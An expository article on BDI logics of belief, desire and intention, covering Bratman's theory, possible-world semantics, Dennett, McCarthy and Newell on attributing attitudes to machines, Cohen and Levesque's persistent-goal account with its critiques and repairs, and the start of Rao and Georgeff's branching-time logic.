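# BDI logics of belief, desire and intention, and logics for attributing attitudes from outside

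## Belief, desire and intention, and two ways of attributing them

A BDI logic is a formal logic with operators for an agent's beliefs, desires (or goals) and intentions. The agent may be a person, a robot or a piece of software. Philosophers and AI researchers have built such logics since the late 1980s to state exactly how a rational agent's attitudes constrain one another and change as the agent acts and learns. One formula might express that a delivery robot intends to reach the third floor, and another might express the general rule that no agent intends what it believes to be impossible.

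A BDI logic usually describes an agent internally, as having states of belief, desire and intention that behave according to specified rules. Other formalisms use external ascription. They start from facts available to an outsider, such as the states a system can be in, the choices open to it or the record of what it has done, and define when those facts justify attributing a belief or a goal to the system. The internal approach owes most to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated intention as a distinct state alongside belief and desire.

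### Why intention needs a place of its own

Decision theorists explain choice by what the agent believes and what it wants. Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that these two are not enough, and Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) summarise his reasons in *BDI Logics*. Desires and intentions are both "pro-attitudes", attitudes that motivate action, but a desire only potentially influences what the agent does, whereas an intention controls it. Someone who intends to lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow makes arrangements today, cancels other plans, and will give the lecture unless something serious interferes. Intentions also have inertia, meaning that the agent does not normally reconsider them. Finally, they guide further reasoning. Once the lecturer has decided to drive, for example, she no longer has a reason to study train timetables.

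In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue that a rational agent should have such an attitude because its time for reasoning is limited. Suppose an agent tried at every moment to work out which available course of action has the highest expected utility. The computation takes time, and meanwhile the world may change in ways that undermine the assumptions it started from. The more complicated the computation, the greater that risk. Many AI planning programs of the period avoided the difficulty only because their designers assumed that the starting situation would not change before the plan was ready.

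An agent who settles some matters in advance avoids much of this work. Once she has decided to attend a meeting, she can stop considering whether to go and start working out how to get there. She can ignore options that would keep her away, and she can plan the rest of the day assuming she will be at the meeting.

To do this work, plans must be fairly stable, because an agent who reconsiders them at every piece of news saves no effort. They should also be partial, since details about a distant future are seldom worth fixing. For example, a person may decide to buy a book today and leave open which route to take and which credit card to use. As time passes, she has to fill in the steps she believes the plan requires, a demand that Bratman and colleagues call means-end coherence. Finally, her plans should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so that she could carry them all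 out in a world where those beliefs are true. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not necessarily with a plan merely to buy it.

Plans can filter options because they need to be consistent. In the architecture that Bratman and colleagues sketch, one component proposes means to ends the agent already intends, and another proposes opportunities that arise from changes in the environment. A compatibility filter then passes on for deliberation only the options that fit the agent's existing plans. The filter must require little computation, so a designer may accept one that sometimes lets an incompatible option through or blocks a compatible one. An override mechanism specifies when an incompatible option should make the agent reconsider the plan it conflicts with. If the override is too sensitive, plans no longer limit deliberation, but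 if it is not sensitive enough, the agent fails to react when events depart from its expectations. Even with an override between these extremes, the filter may block an option without triggering the override, although deliberation would have led the agent to switch to that option. Only an outside observer can detect this. Missing such an option does not by itself make the design a bad one, since deliberation takes time and crowds out other activity.

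Meyer and colleagues point out that the filter is subtler than a consistency check. Someone may believe that she will be at her desk at noon only because she has planned nothing else. Going out to lunch would contradict that belief, but she would no longer hold it once she accepted an invitation, so the option is admissible. An option is inadmissible when the conflict would remain after she adopted the new intention. Bratman also allows an agent to give up an intention only if she has achieved it, believes it is impossible, or has abandoned a further intention that it served.

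The argument from limited time makes a strong case that an agent with little time needs some state that is stable, filters options and prompts further planning. It does not show that this state could never be a combination of beliefs and desires, such as a stored preference together with the belief that recalculating is not worth the trouble. Bratman rejects any such reduction, but the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who gave the theory one of its first formal versions, defined intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. Meyer and colleagues find this surprising given Bratman's position. Bratman's second reason for plans is that they help agents coordinate with other people and coordinate their own earlier and later actions. This reason might still apply to an agent with unlimited computing power, although the argument from limited time would not.

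### Belief as a set of possible worlds

To turn this theory into a logic, one needs a definition of when a sentence about an agent's attitudes is true. Most BDI logics use possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and an accessibility relation picks out, from each world, the worlds compatible with what the agent believes there. Writing Bel φ for "the agent believes that φ", the rule is:

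Bel φ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w.

Consider Ann, who has just woken up, and three worlds that differ in the weather and in the seven o'clock train.

| World | Weather | Seven o'clock train |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | rain | running |
| w2 | rain | not running |
| w3 | dry | running |

Suppose there are three worlds, w1, w2 and w3, where w3 is the actual world and only w1 and w2 are accessible to Ann from any of the three. It rains in w1 and w2 but not in w3, so Ann wrongly believes that it is raining. The train runs in w1 but not in w2, so she believes neither that it is running nor that it is not. An agent is ignorant about something when the accessible worlds differ on it, and can have a false belief only when the actual world is not among them. Logicians treat desires and intentions in the same way, with further accessibility relations for the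 worlds that fit what the agent wants or intends.

The standard logic of belief, KD45, is named after its four axioms. By K, an agent who believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, also believes ψ. K holds for any accessibility relation. Each of the other three axioms, as Meyer and colleagues set them out, corresponds to a restriction on that relation.

| Condition on the accessibility relation | Axiom | In words |
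|---|---|---|
| Serial: every world has at least one accessible world | D: Bel φ → ¬Bel ¬φ | The agent's beliefs are consistent |
| Transitive: if u is accessible from w, and v from u, then v is accessible from w | 4: Bel φ → Bel Bel φ | The agent believes that it has the beliefs it has |
| Euclidean: if u and v are both accessible from w, then v is accessible from u | 5: ¬Bel φ → Bel ¬Bel φ | The agent believes that it lacks the beliefs it lacks |

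Ann's relation meets all three conditions, because the same two worlds are accessible from every world. At w1 and w2 she has no belief about the train, so at w3 she believes she has none. KD45 has no axiom that beliefs are true. Adding one would require every world to be accessible from itself, and w3 is not.

The truth rule also implies that Ann believes everything that follows logically from her beliefs. If ψ follows from sentences she believes, those sentences are all true at each accessible world, so ψ is true there too, and she believes it. She also believes every logical truth, because logical truths hold at every world. This idealisation is called logical omniscience. It implies, for example, that anyone who believes the rules of chess and knows the position on the board also believes the correct answer to whether White can force a win. The idealisation fits poorly with Bratman's theory,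 because his case for intention began with agents who cannot think everything through, while a logician who adds intentions to KD45 starts with an agent who has already done so. Later researchers have responded with explicitly stored beliefs, among other devices.

The models can treat time as linear or branching. In linear time each moment has a single future, so a world is one complete course of events. If Ann misses the train in w1, only another world can represent her catching it. In branching time a moment may have several futures, so a world is shaped like a tree. A formula can then distinguish what Ann will do on one branch from what she could do on another, and her uncertainty about which tree she is in is separate from the several futures possible within each tree. Cohen and Levesque chose linear time, while Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who published a rival logic at about the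 same time, chose branching time.

### Three questions about an attribution

Different users may use the sentence "the robot believes that the door is open", or in symbols Bel_r(open), where r stands for the robot, for different purposes. The robot's own program may store an equivalent of the sentence and draw inferences from it. A designer may write it into a specification before any program exists. An observer may use it to predict that the robot will head for the doorway.

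A separate question is whether the sentence describes something inside the robot, such as an entry in its memory, or a pattern in its behaviour, such as moving towards the door whenever someone tells it to leave.

In a BDI logic, whether a robot has a belief depends on the accessibility relation, which the author of the model stipulates. BDI logics in their plain form are ungrounded, meaning that nothing in an actual robot need correspond to that relation until somebody supplies a link. In an external account, the theorist starts with facts about the system, such as the states it can be in or the moves it has made, and applies a definition to those facts to determine whether the robot has the belief.

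Internal description and external ascription differ over what the formulas describe and, above all, over what makes an attribution true. Who uses the logic does little to distinguish them. "Internal" does not mean "from the agent's own point of view", since a theorist writes BDI formulas in the third person, just as an observer would, and the subscript in Bel_r names the robot from outside. The two labels also do not name organised schools. Meyer and colleagues, in a survey of BDI logics, count Daniel Dennett among Bratman's forerunners, and Dennett is also one of the main philosophical sources of the external view.

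### Dennett, McCarthy and Newell

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways a person playing against a chess computer might try to predict its moves. From the physical stance, she would apply the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, she would assume that the program works as designed and follow its instructions step by step, but the best chess programs were already too complex for this, even for their own designers. Her remaining option is the intentional stance, from which she would ask which move is most rational, given the goals of chess, its rules and the information available to the machine. Anyone who adopts this stance treats the computer as having beliefs and desires.

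Dennett thinks it is misplaced to ask whether a computer really has beliefs and desires. His definition of an intentional system requires only that someone can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the predictions stay the same if these are called "information" and "goal-specifications" instead. The choice of stance is pragmatic. A machine's opponent may take the intentional stance towards it, its redesigner the design stance and its repairman the physical stance, and the three stances do not contradict one another.

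Dennett also recognizes that beliefs and desires cannot be inferred from behaviour one at a time. An action is evidence of a belief only if we assume some desire, and of a desire only if we assume some belief. In one of his examples, a mouse sees a cat waiting to its left and cheese to its right. We ascribe to it a desire to eat and a desire to avoid the cat, and predict that it will go right. But a mouse that cared only about cheese, or only about avoiding cats, would also go right, so we cannot tell from this movement alone which desires the mouse has. Anyone who attributes attitudes from outside faces this underdetermination, where several attributions fit the same evidence. For living creatures, Dennett bases the attributions on the needs of survival, regularities of behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has produced a good design.

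Logical omniscience arises here too. Dennett holds that an observer who ascribes some beliefs to a system must also suppose that it believes what follows from them. Otherwise she cannot rule out that it will do something utterly stupid given those beliefs, and so cannot predict its behaviour. Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, a draft paper, objects that this attributes too much. A chess player who runs short of time may miss a winning line even though he knows the rules and can see the position, yet an observer using the strategy would predict that he finds it. She would also predict that nearly every student does very well in a first-year logic exam. In later work Dennett replied that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances dictate. Jago doubts that any method exists for this revision, because a mathematician may see remote consequences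 in the field she has worked on for months and miss much simpler ones elsewhere, so no single measure of reasoning power will fit her. The objection is a good one against the claim that ideal reasoning captures what people believe, but it has less force when an observer needs only a rough prediction.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was willing to consider a machine's internal workings. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979) holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. Ascription is most straightforward when we know a system's structure, but most useful when we hardly know it. It can still help when we have a complete program listing, because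 we may be unable to observe the program's current state, a simulation may be far too slow, and a programmer can often find a fault faster by diagnosing a false belief than by reading code.

McCarthy's definition has two layers. The first is a predicate B(s, p), which holds when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. McCarthy does not think that one such predicate could be given for all machines, so he adds a second-order definition, a set of criteria for judging any proposed B for a given machine in a given world. According to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the beliefs ascribed by a good B include the fairly obvious consequences of other beliefs, are as consistent as possible, and change in reasonable ways, for instance through observation. If some of the beliefs express goals, the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve them. A good B is also economical,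 so it ascribes no beliefs to stones. McCarthy requires only that beliefs include obvious consequences, which is a weaker condition than those in KD45 or Dennett's account.

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that switches the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. He concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. Doing so was somewhat more useful when the upstairs of his own house overheated, because he could ask whether one of the thermostats had a false belief. Neither the upstairs thermostat nor the one on the furnace did. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but failed because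 a valve was stuck.

But even the thermostat can also be described as having one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and McCarthy finds it unclear which description is better. For such cases, he proposes that a system definitely believes only what every reasonably good B ascribes to it. A long cryptogram almost never has two very different solutions, and he conjectures that the same will hold for belief ascriptions to systems of practical interest. Otherwise, he argues, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities when we ascribe beliefs to our acquaintances.

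Allen Newell, another founder of the field, reached a similar view by asking what programmers mean when they say a program knows something. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, adds a new level to the hierarchy engineers use to describe a computer, which runs from electronic devices up to programs and their symbols. A knowledge-level description includes only an agent's goals, possible actions and knowledge. The agent follows one law, the principle of rationality: if it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this law. (Newell's "knowledge" need not be true, so philosophers would call it belief.) The machine's data structures and processes together realise the knowledge, so it cannot be identified with any particular structure. The observer can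 ascribe it without considering either.

Newell accepts that ascribed knowledge is logically closed and that nobody draws every consequence of what they know. He defends the knowledge level as an approximation. It works well for predicting that someone will find the bedroom in her own house, but badly for predicting what a person can prove from unfamiliar axioms in a short time, which requires a model of the actual processing at the symbol level. The knowledge level may also fail to determine what an agent does, even when the observer knows everything relevant. Newell illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must direct her lover to one of two doors, one hiding her rival and the other a tiger. A complete account of her knowledge and conflicting goals does not determine which door she will choose.

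Newell notes that his view is close to Dennett's, but that for Dennett a stance belongs to whoever adopts it. Newell holds instead that the levels of a computer system really exist and that the knowledge level is a scientific hypothesis that could turn out false. He disagreed with McCarthy about who should use logic. Newell thought it was the right tool for a theorist analysing what an agent knows, but often a poor one for the agent's own reasoning. He once suggested to McCarthy in public that logic was only for the theorist, and McCarthy flatly denied it.

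## Cohen and Levesque: intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), define an intention as a goal that the agent keeps until it believes that it has succeeded or cannot succeed. Their logic has basic operators for belief, goals and events, but its intention operator is shorthand for a longer formula. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, points out that Cohen and Levesque meant the logic as a specification for agent designers, not as something an agent would use to reason about its own attitudes or anyone else's.

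### Courses of events

Time in this logic is linear and has no beginning or end. A possible world is a function from the integers, which mark successive moments, to events. A formula is true or false in a given world at a given moment. The logic has four main operators.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (HAPPENS a) | The sequence of events a comes next |
| (DONE a) | The sequence a has just finished |
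| (BEL x p) | p is true now in every world compatible with what agent x believes |
| (GOAL x p) | p is true now in every world compatible with x's goals |

Writing (DONE x a) or (HAPPENS x a) adds that x is the agent of a. A semicolon joins one action to the next, and a question mark turns a formula into a test, which takes no time and succeeds only if the formula is true. So (HAPPENS a; p?) means that a comes next and p is true when it ends. A few abbreviations describe the future:

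- ◇p, "eventually p", means that p is true now or after some sequence of events.
- □p, "always p", means that p is true now and will stay true.
- (LATER p) means that p is false now but will be true at some later moment.
- (BEFORE p q) means that if q ever becomes true, p becomes true no later than q does.

The belief relation satisfies the KD45 conditions. The goal relation only has to be serial, which makes the agent's goals consistent with one another. Cohen and Levesque then add a realism condition: every world compatible with the agent's goals must also be compatible with its beliefs. The agent therefore chooses among the courses of events it considers possible. (Rao and Georgeff's logic has a condition that runs roughly the other way, from goals to beliefs.)

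Realism has two consequences. If an agent believes p, then p is true in all its belief worlds and therefore in all its goal worlds, so the agent has the goal that p. For example, someone who believes that taxes will rise has the "goal" that taxes will rise. And if an agent has the goal that p and believes that p implies q, it also has the goal that q. A goal in this technical sense is anything true in all the courses of events that the agent has chosen, whether or not the agent likes it. The word "choice" in the paper's title is closer to this meaning than "goal" is, and Meyer and colleagues call it "realistic preference".

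### From goals to intentions

To get closer to the ordinary notion of a goal, Cohen and Levesque define an achievement goal, which concerns something the agent believes to be false now and has chosen to make true later:

(A-GOAL x p) ≡ (GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p)

This excludes things that the agent already believes to be true. A persistent goal is an achievement goal that the agent will not drop too early:

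(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (A-GOAL x p) ∧ (BEFORE [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)] ¬(GOAL x (LATER p)))

Under the last part, x can give up the goal only after coming to believe that p is true or that p will never be true. A robot with a persistent goal of delivering a parcel may give up the goal when it believes that the parcel has arrived or that delivery is impossible, but not because it has lost interest.

The BEFORE condition is about what the agent will actually do, not its present state of mind. Two robots could have the same beliefs and goals this morning, but only one has a persistent goal, because the other will drop its goal this afternoon for no reason. An agent can therefore be wrong about its own commitments, as Creel observes. Meyer and colleagues suggest adding conditions under which an agent always believes it has the preferences it has, and they hold that agents then also recognise their own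 intentions. The conditions give this result for achievement goals, but something more seems necessary for persistent goals, since the actual future may differ from the futures the agent considers possible.

Persistent goals also have a weaker logic than plain goals. Someone who has lost her left glove may have a persistent goal of having both gloves, but not of having the right one, because she believes she already has it. An agent may also have a persistent goal of being in Paris and another of being in Rome without having a persistent goal of being in both at once. Logically equivalent formulas are still interchangeable.

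An agent that could drop goals only on these terms would be too stubborn. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who comes back to her dormitory late at night without a key and plans to climb over the wall. Another student then arrives and opens the door. Climbing the wall is still possible and she has not done it, but she no longer has any reason to. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a persistent goal relative to a condition q, which stands for the agent's reason:

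(P-R-GOAL x p q) ≡ (A-GOAL x p) ∧ (BEFORE [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)] ¬(GOAL x (LATER p)))

The condition (BEL x ¬q) is an escape clause. If q is "there is no easier way in", the student may give up climbing once she believes there is an easier way. This corresponds to Bratman's rule that an agent may abandon an intention when it abandons the further intention that the first one served. But the definition puts no restrictions on q, and Meyer and colleagues remark that such a general condition makes it hard to prove anything beyond specific cases. The rest of the theory is easier to follow without the escape clause.

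An intention is a persistent goal about the agent's own action. The definition of an intention to do something is:

(INTEND1 x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x [DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a])

So x is committed to having done a immediately after believing that a was about to happen. If the definition left out this belief, x could fulfil its intention by doing a without realising it.

An agent may also intend to bring something about without yet knowing how:

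(INTEND2 x p) ≡ (P-GOAL x ∃e [DONE x (B ∧ G)?; e; p?])

where B stands for the belief condition (BEL x ∃e′ (HAPPENS x e′; p?)), and G stands for the goal condition ¬(GOAL x ¬(HAPPENS x e; p?)).

Here x is committed to having done some sequence of events e that ended with p true. Just before starting e, x must have believed that it was about to do something that would bring about p. It need not have known every detail of e, but its goals must not have ruled out e bringing about p.

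Cohen and Levesque include this second condition because of an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, his agitation makes him swerve and kill someone crossing the road, who turns out to be his uncle. When he set off, the man believed that he would do something that would kill his uncle. But in every course of events he had chosen, he killed his uncle in some other way, so his goals ruled out killing him through this drive. The death therefore does not fulfil his intention.

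### Seven requirements on intention

Cohen and Levesque require their definition of intention to account for the three roles that Bratman gives intentions in practical reasoning and for four further properties. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger 2007) goes through all seven while testing a revised theory. Under the original definitions, these properties depend on the following features.

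| Requirement | What secures it |
|---|---|
| An intention poses a problem: the agent must find a way to achieve it | To fulfil an INTEND2 intention, the agent must believe, just before acting, that it is about to do something that will work |
| Intentions screen out other intentions that conflict with them | Goals are consistent and realistic, so an agent that believes doing a would rule out b for ever cannot intend to do a and then b |
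| The agent tracks whether its attempts succeed | After a failed attempt, the BEFORE condition preserves the goal as long as the agent thinks success possible |
| The agent believes that it can succeed | Realism: in at least one belief world, it succeeds |
| The agent does not believe that it will fail for ever | Realism, for the same reason |
| Under certain conditions, the agent believes that it will succeed | A theorem about persistent goals |
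| The agent need not intend all the side effects it expects | The BEFORE condition, but only in some cases |

The requirements about possible success and permanent failure amount to the same condition here, because in linear time an agent can represent a possible success only as a world it has not ruled out. The first requirement holds in a limited sense, since the agent must have some plan in mind when it acts, but the definition does not require it to start planning early enough.

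The theorem in the sixth row is called "From persistence to eventualities". Suppose that an agent has a persistent goal that p, is right whenever it believes p, and will not come to believe p impossible before dropping the goal. Then p will eventually be true. The proof assumes that no agent keeps an achievement goal for ever, so the agent will eventually drop this one. It can do so only after coming to believe that p is true or that p is impossible, and we have supposed that it will not come to believe p impossible first. So at some point it believes p, and since it is right about p, p is true. An agent who believes that these conditions hold in its own case will also believe that it will succeed.

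### The dentist

The seventh requirement concerns the side-effect problem. A person who intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt does not usually intend to be in pain. But under realism, an agent who has a goal also has its believed consequences as goals, so the logic seems to imply that she intends the pain.

Suppose Ann has a decayed tooth that does not hurt yet. She wants treatment and believes that treatment always hurts. Consider three courses of events.

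| Course of events | Treatment | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | tomorrow | tomorrow, during treatment |
| c2 | never | never |
| c3 | tomorrow, with an anaesthetic | never |

Given what Ann believes, only c1 and c2 are possible. Her goal worlds must be among these, and since she wants treatment, c1 is the only one left. In c1 she will be in pain tomorrow, so she has the goal of being in pain later. She also believes that she is not in pain now. Pain therefore meets both conditions for an achievement goal. The same reasoning works for any treatment T and pain P:

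(GOAL x (LATER T)) ∧ (BEL x ¬P) ∧ (BEL x □(T → P)) → (A-GOAL x P)

Suppose that a friend tells Ann this evening about anaesthetics. She then considers c3 possible too, and makes it her only goal world. She still has the goal of treatment, but she has dropped the goal of pain. When she dropped it, she did not believe that she was in pain, nor that she never would be, since she had not ruled out c1. An agent must believe one or the other before dropping a persistent goal. So pain was never a persistent goal of hers, even this morning, and she never intended it. Only the BEFORE condition gives this result, since pain met all the other conditions.

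The result depends on Ann changing her mind about the link between treatment and pain. If she never hears of anaesthetics, she keeps the goal of pain until the dentist starts work, and then she believes she is in pain. This satisfies the BEFORE condition, so pain was a persistent goal all along. If she also expects to keep believing in the link, the same argument applies to the longer formula for INTEND2, and she intends to bring about her own pain.

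Even a permanent belief in the link does not always have this effect, and Creel lists the general principle among those that fail. If Ann's tooth already hurts, she does not believe that she is free of pain, so pain cannot be an achievement goal. If the only dentist leaves town and she gives up treatment as impossible, she can drop the goal of pain while still thinking that the tooth may start to hurt, so the goal was not persistent. But in the most ordinary case, where a patient without pain goes to the dentist and everything happens as she expects, the definition implies that she intends the pain.

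Creel and colleagues admit that persistent goals exclude side effects "for the wrong reasons", and cite an analysis by the philosopher Francesco Orilia. We would normally say that Ann does not intend the pain because it plays no part in her plan. She takes no steps to make sure it happens, and if the treatment turned out to be painless, she would not look for another way to get hurt. This is true whether or not she ever hears of anaesthetics. The definition depends on what she will actually come to believe, when it should depend on what she would do if her beliefs changed.

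Another solution is to stop goals from carrying over to their believed consequences at all. Meyer and colleagues describe a logic by Su and colleagues that replaces the accessibility relation for preference with a neighbourhood structure, which in effect lists the propositions an agent prefers. An agent can then prefer treatment and believe that treatment hurts without preferring pain, but it still cannot prefer the opposite of what it believes. However, an agent who prefers "p and q" no longer has to prefer p and prefer q, so an agent who prefers to have a bicycle and a helmet might not prefer to have a helmet.

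### Singh's counterexamples

The best-known criticism of the theory is Munindar Singh's *A Critical Examination of the Cohen-Levesque Theory of Intentions* (1992), which Creel discusses at length. Singh first attacks the theorem that persistent goals come true. He imagines having a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. In the example, Singh never comes to believe that Kohl won't get there, and he is right whenever he believes that Kohl is there. By the theorem, Kohl will reach the summit, even if Singh does nothing to bring it about and Kohl never hears of the goal.

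Singh concludes that the theorem derives too much about the world from too little about the agent. It does not require the agent to be able to achieve its goal, or to try. The theory also has no rule against putting off action for ever, and no "fairness" assumption that an action attempted often enough will eventually succeed.

However, the theorem does not mean that wanting Kohl to climb Everest can make him do it. Suppose that Kohl never climbs it. Singh will still drop the goal at some point, because the theory assumes that every agent does. He will not believe that Kohl has succeeded, since he is right about such things, and he will not believe that success is impossible. So he will drop the goal without either of the permitted reasons, which means it was never a persistent goal. Singh says he can "easily" have this goal, but whether he has it depends on what Kohl does. The theorem is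 consistent only because the definition makes a person's commitments depend on events that may have nothing to do with him.

Singh's next counterexample uses repetition against Cohen and Levesque's claim that an agent who intends to do a and then b also intends to do a. For them, an intention to do a is a persistent goal of having done a, and an agent can have that goal only if it believes the goal is not already met. An agent that knows it has just done a therefore cannot intend to do a, even if it intends to do a again and then b. On this definition, a person who jumps for a ledge, misses and immediately decides to jump again and grab it would not intend the second jump.

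The last problem arises when an agent has several things to do. Singh describes an agent running a cafeteria who receives one order for coffee and one for tea. For each order, it must pick up a cup, pour the drink and take it to the table. The agent picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, perhaps because it does not know which pot is ready, then pours coffee and serves it. But under the definition, it fulfils its intention to serve coffee only if it believed, before picking up the cup, that it was about to carry out the whole sequence. It did not believe this, so it has not fulfilled the intention.

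Creel replies that the agent could still have both intentions, because it could expect to carry out each sequence later in the required way. This is correct, but it makes the agent's behaviour stranger. After serving the coffee, the agent would still have a persistent goal of serving it with the right belief beforehand. To drop this goal, it would have to serve another coffee, this time deciding on the drink before touching the cup, or come to believe that it could never do so.

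The cafeteria example seems more damaging than the one about Kohl, because it involves no unusual assumptions. An agent with the partial plans that Bratman recommends often starts acting before it has settled the details. INTEND1 fits only an agent that has decided on the whole sequence before it begins. INTEND2 requires only that the agent believe something it is about to do will work, but the cafeteria agent may not even be sure that it will serve coffee next. The theory also has no account of how an agent turns a general intention into more specific ones over time.

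### Bratman's objection to reducing intention

Bratman denies that intention can be reduced to belief and desire, which seems to count against any definition of this kind. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) find his argument convincing, and their own logic has a basic operator for intention.

The definition differs somewhat from the reduction of intention to belief and desire that Bratman rejected. GOAL describes the courses of events an agent has chosen, whereas a desire is something the agent may never act on. The definition also includes a condition on how the agent's goals will change, which no combination of present beliefs and desires could express. Someone who wants a new job and believes she could get one counts as intending to get one only if she has chosen to and will persist.

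But part of Bratman's objection still applies, because for him an intention is what makes an agent resist reconsidering. The definition makes keeping the goal part of having the intention, so the intention cannot explain why the agent keeps it. An agent satisfies the formula whether it persists because it has a sensible policy about when to reconsider or because nothing happens to distract it. This matters less if the logic is used as a specification. A designer can use it to check whether a program drops its goals only under the permitted conditions, but she has to work out by other means how to build such a program.

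### Repairs

Creel and colleagues respond to Singh by distinguishing two strengths of intention. An agent weakly intends p if it has a persistent goal of having done something that brought p about. It strongly intends p if there is also a particular sequence of actions that it believes it is about to carry out and believes will bring about p. The cafeteria agent weakly intends to serve both drinks when it picks up the cup, and it forms a strong intention only when it chooses a pot.

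For intentions to act, they add the outcome the agent expects. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe can intend to swing it again because he wants a deeper cut this time. This solves the problem of repetition when successive actions have different purposes. Creel acknowledges that an agent that merely reacts to its surroundings might aim at the same outcome twice in a row, but thinks that designers of such agents have no use for a logic of intention.

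To deal with the Everest example, Creel and colleagues drop the assumption that every agent eventually gives up its goals. They assume instead that an agent with a persistent goal will eventually form a strong intention to achieve it, unless it comes to believe the goal impossible before dropping it. Success then depends on the agent acting and on its plan working as it believes. This puts action back into the theory, but the new assumption is demanding, because a person who stays committed to a goal and never concludes that it is impossible must at some point have a plan she is certain will work. The weaker notion of intention also loses an advantage of the original, since Chisholm's nephew now fulfils his weak intention to kill his uncle when he runs him over by accident.

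David Sadek proposed weakening the realism condition. Meyer and colleagues explain that he requires only that the agent's goal worlds and belief worlds share at least one world. An agent then no longer has everything it believes as a goal, but it still cannot have a goal that contradicts its beliefs.

This condition, called weak realism, also changes the dentist example. Ann can now have both c1 and c3 as goal worlds, although she believes that c3 will not happen. She has treatment in both but pain only in c1, so treatment is a goal and pain is not, even if she never stops believing that treatment hurts. But the change also affects what she has to do to get treatment. If she believes that she will be treated only if she phones the dentist, strong realism makes phoning one of her goals. Weak realism does not, because her goal worlds may include one where she is treated without phoning. Strong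 realism thus makes both necessary means and side effects goals, while weak realism guarantees neither. The two conditions do not distinguish means from side effects, since both are things that the agent believes will be true if it succeeds.

Herzig and Longin, in *C&L intention revisited* (2004), rebuild the theory in a simpler propositional logic, for which they give a complete set of axioms, and revise the definition of an achievement goal. In their version, as Meyer and colleagues present it, an agent has an achievement goal p when it has the goal of eventually believing p and does not believe p now. They argue that an agent should at some stage be able to drop an intention because it has succeeded, which requires the agent to believe that the intention has succeeded. Suppose a general sends a message and is sure that he will never find out whether it arrived. Herzig and Longin's definition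 rules out an achievement goal that the message arrives, while the original definition allows it even though he expects never to be able to regard the goal as achieved.

They also weaken the requirement that the agent believes p to be false. An agent who is unsure whether the message has arrived should normally keep trying, but under the original definition this is not an achievement goal. This change seems right. Requiring a goal of coming to believe p is more questionable, because people pursue ends they will never see achieved. A woman who makes a will so that her grandchildren will have money after her death does not expect to find out whether they receive it.

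Other changes concern the link between the agent's action and the result. Sadek and Philippe Bretier noticed that an agent often achieves its goal by getting someone else to act. Their definition therefore allows the agent's action to start a process that leads to p later, as when a manager asks an assistant to book a room. They also considered a stronger definition, under which an agent wants to perform every action it believes would achieve its goal. Herzig and Longin objected that this commits the agent to illegal or very costly means. For example, someone who intends to go to Paris during a train strike might be committed to stealing a car.

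Emiliano Lorini and Andreas Herzig added the notion of an attempt. An intention normally leads an agent to try to do something, but trying does not guarantee success. Their central principle, in Meyer and colleagues' summary, is that "can and attempts implies does", meaning that if an agent intends to perform a feasible action, the action will take place. A robot that tries to open a door will succeed if the door is unlocked, and will still have tried if it is locked. This adds the agent's ability and effort, which Singh found missing from the theorem about persistent goals. It also requires a richer model of time, because in a linear model an action that the agent does not perform is absent from that world. Lorini and Herzig therefore need one operator for what the agent does and another for what it could do.

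## Rao and Georgeff: intention in branching time

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, belief, goal and intention each have their own basic operator. Commitment comes from further axioms about when an agent may drop an intention, not from the meaning of the intention operator. A designer can choose different axioms for different agents.

### Worlds as trees

Each possible world in this logic is a time tree, a branching structure in which a moment has only one past but can have several futures. A path is one complete future, an endless sequence of moments. Events label the steps from one moment to the next, and each label shows whether the event succeeded or failed. Rao and Georgeff include failure because robbing a bank, trying and failing to rob it, and never trying have different consequences.

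Suppose that Ann, whose tooth needs treatment, can phone the dentist or wait. These options are two branches of one tree. Whether the dentist has a free appointment is not up to her. If she does not know, she considers two trees possible, one in which phoning leads to treatment and one in which it does not. A decision tree contains the same distinction, since the agent chooses at some nodes and chance determines the outcome at others. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Deliberation and Its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, give a method for translating decision trees into possible worlds, in which each outcome of a chance node corresponds to a separate world and each option at a decision node corresponds to a branch within a world. Choice and chance are not perfectly separated, however, because a single tree may contain one branch on which an attempt succeeds and another on which it fails.

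The language has two kinds of formula. State formulas are true or false at a moment, and path formulas are true or false along a path. Two operators, based on a temporal logic for reasoning about programs called CTL*, turn path formulas into state formulas:

- optional(ψ) is true at a moment if ψ is true on at least one path starting there.
- inevitable(ψ) is true at a moment if ψ is true on every path starting there.

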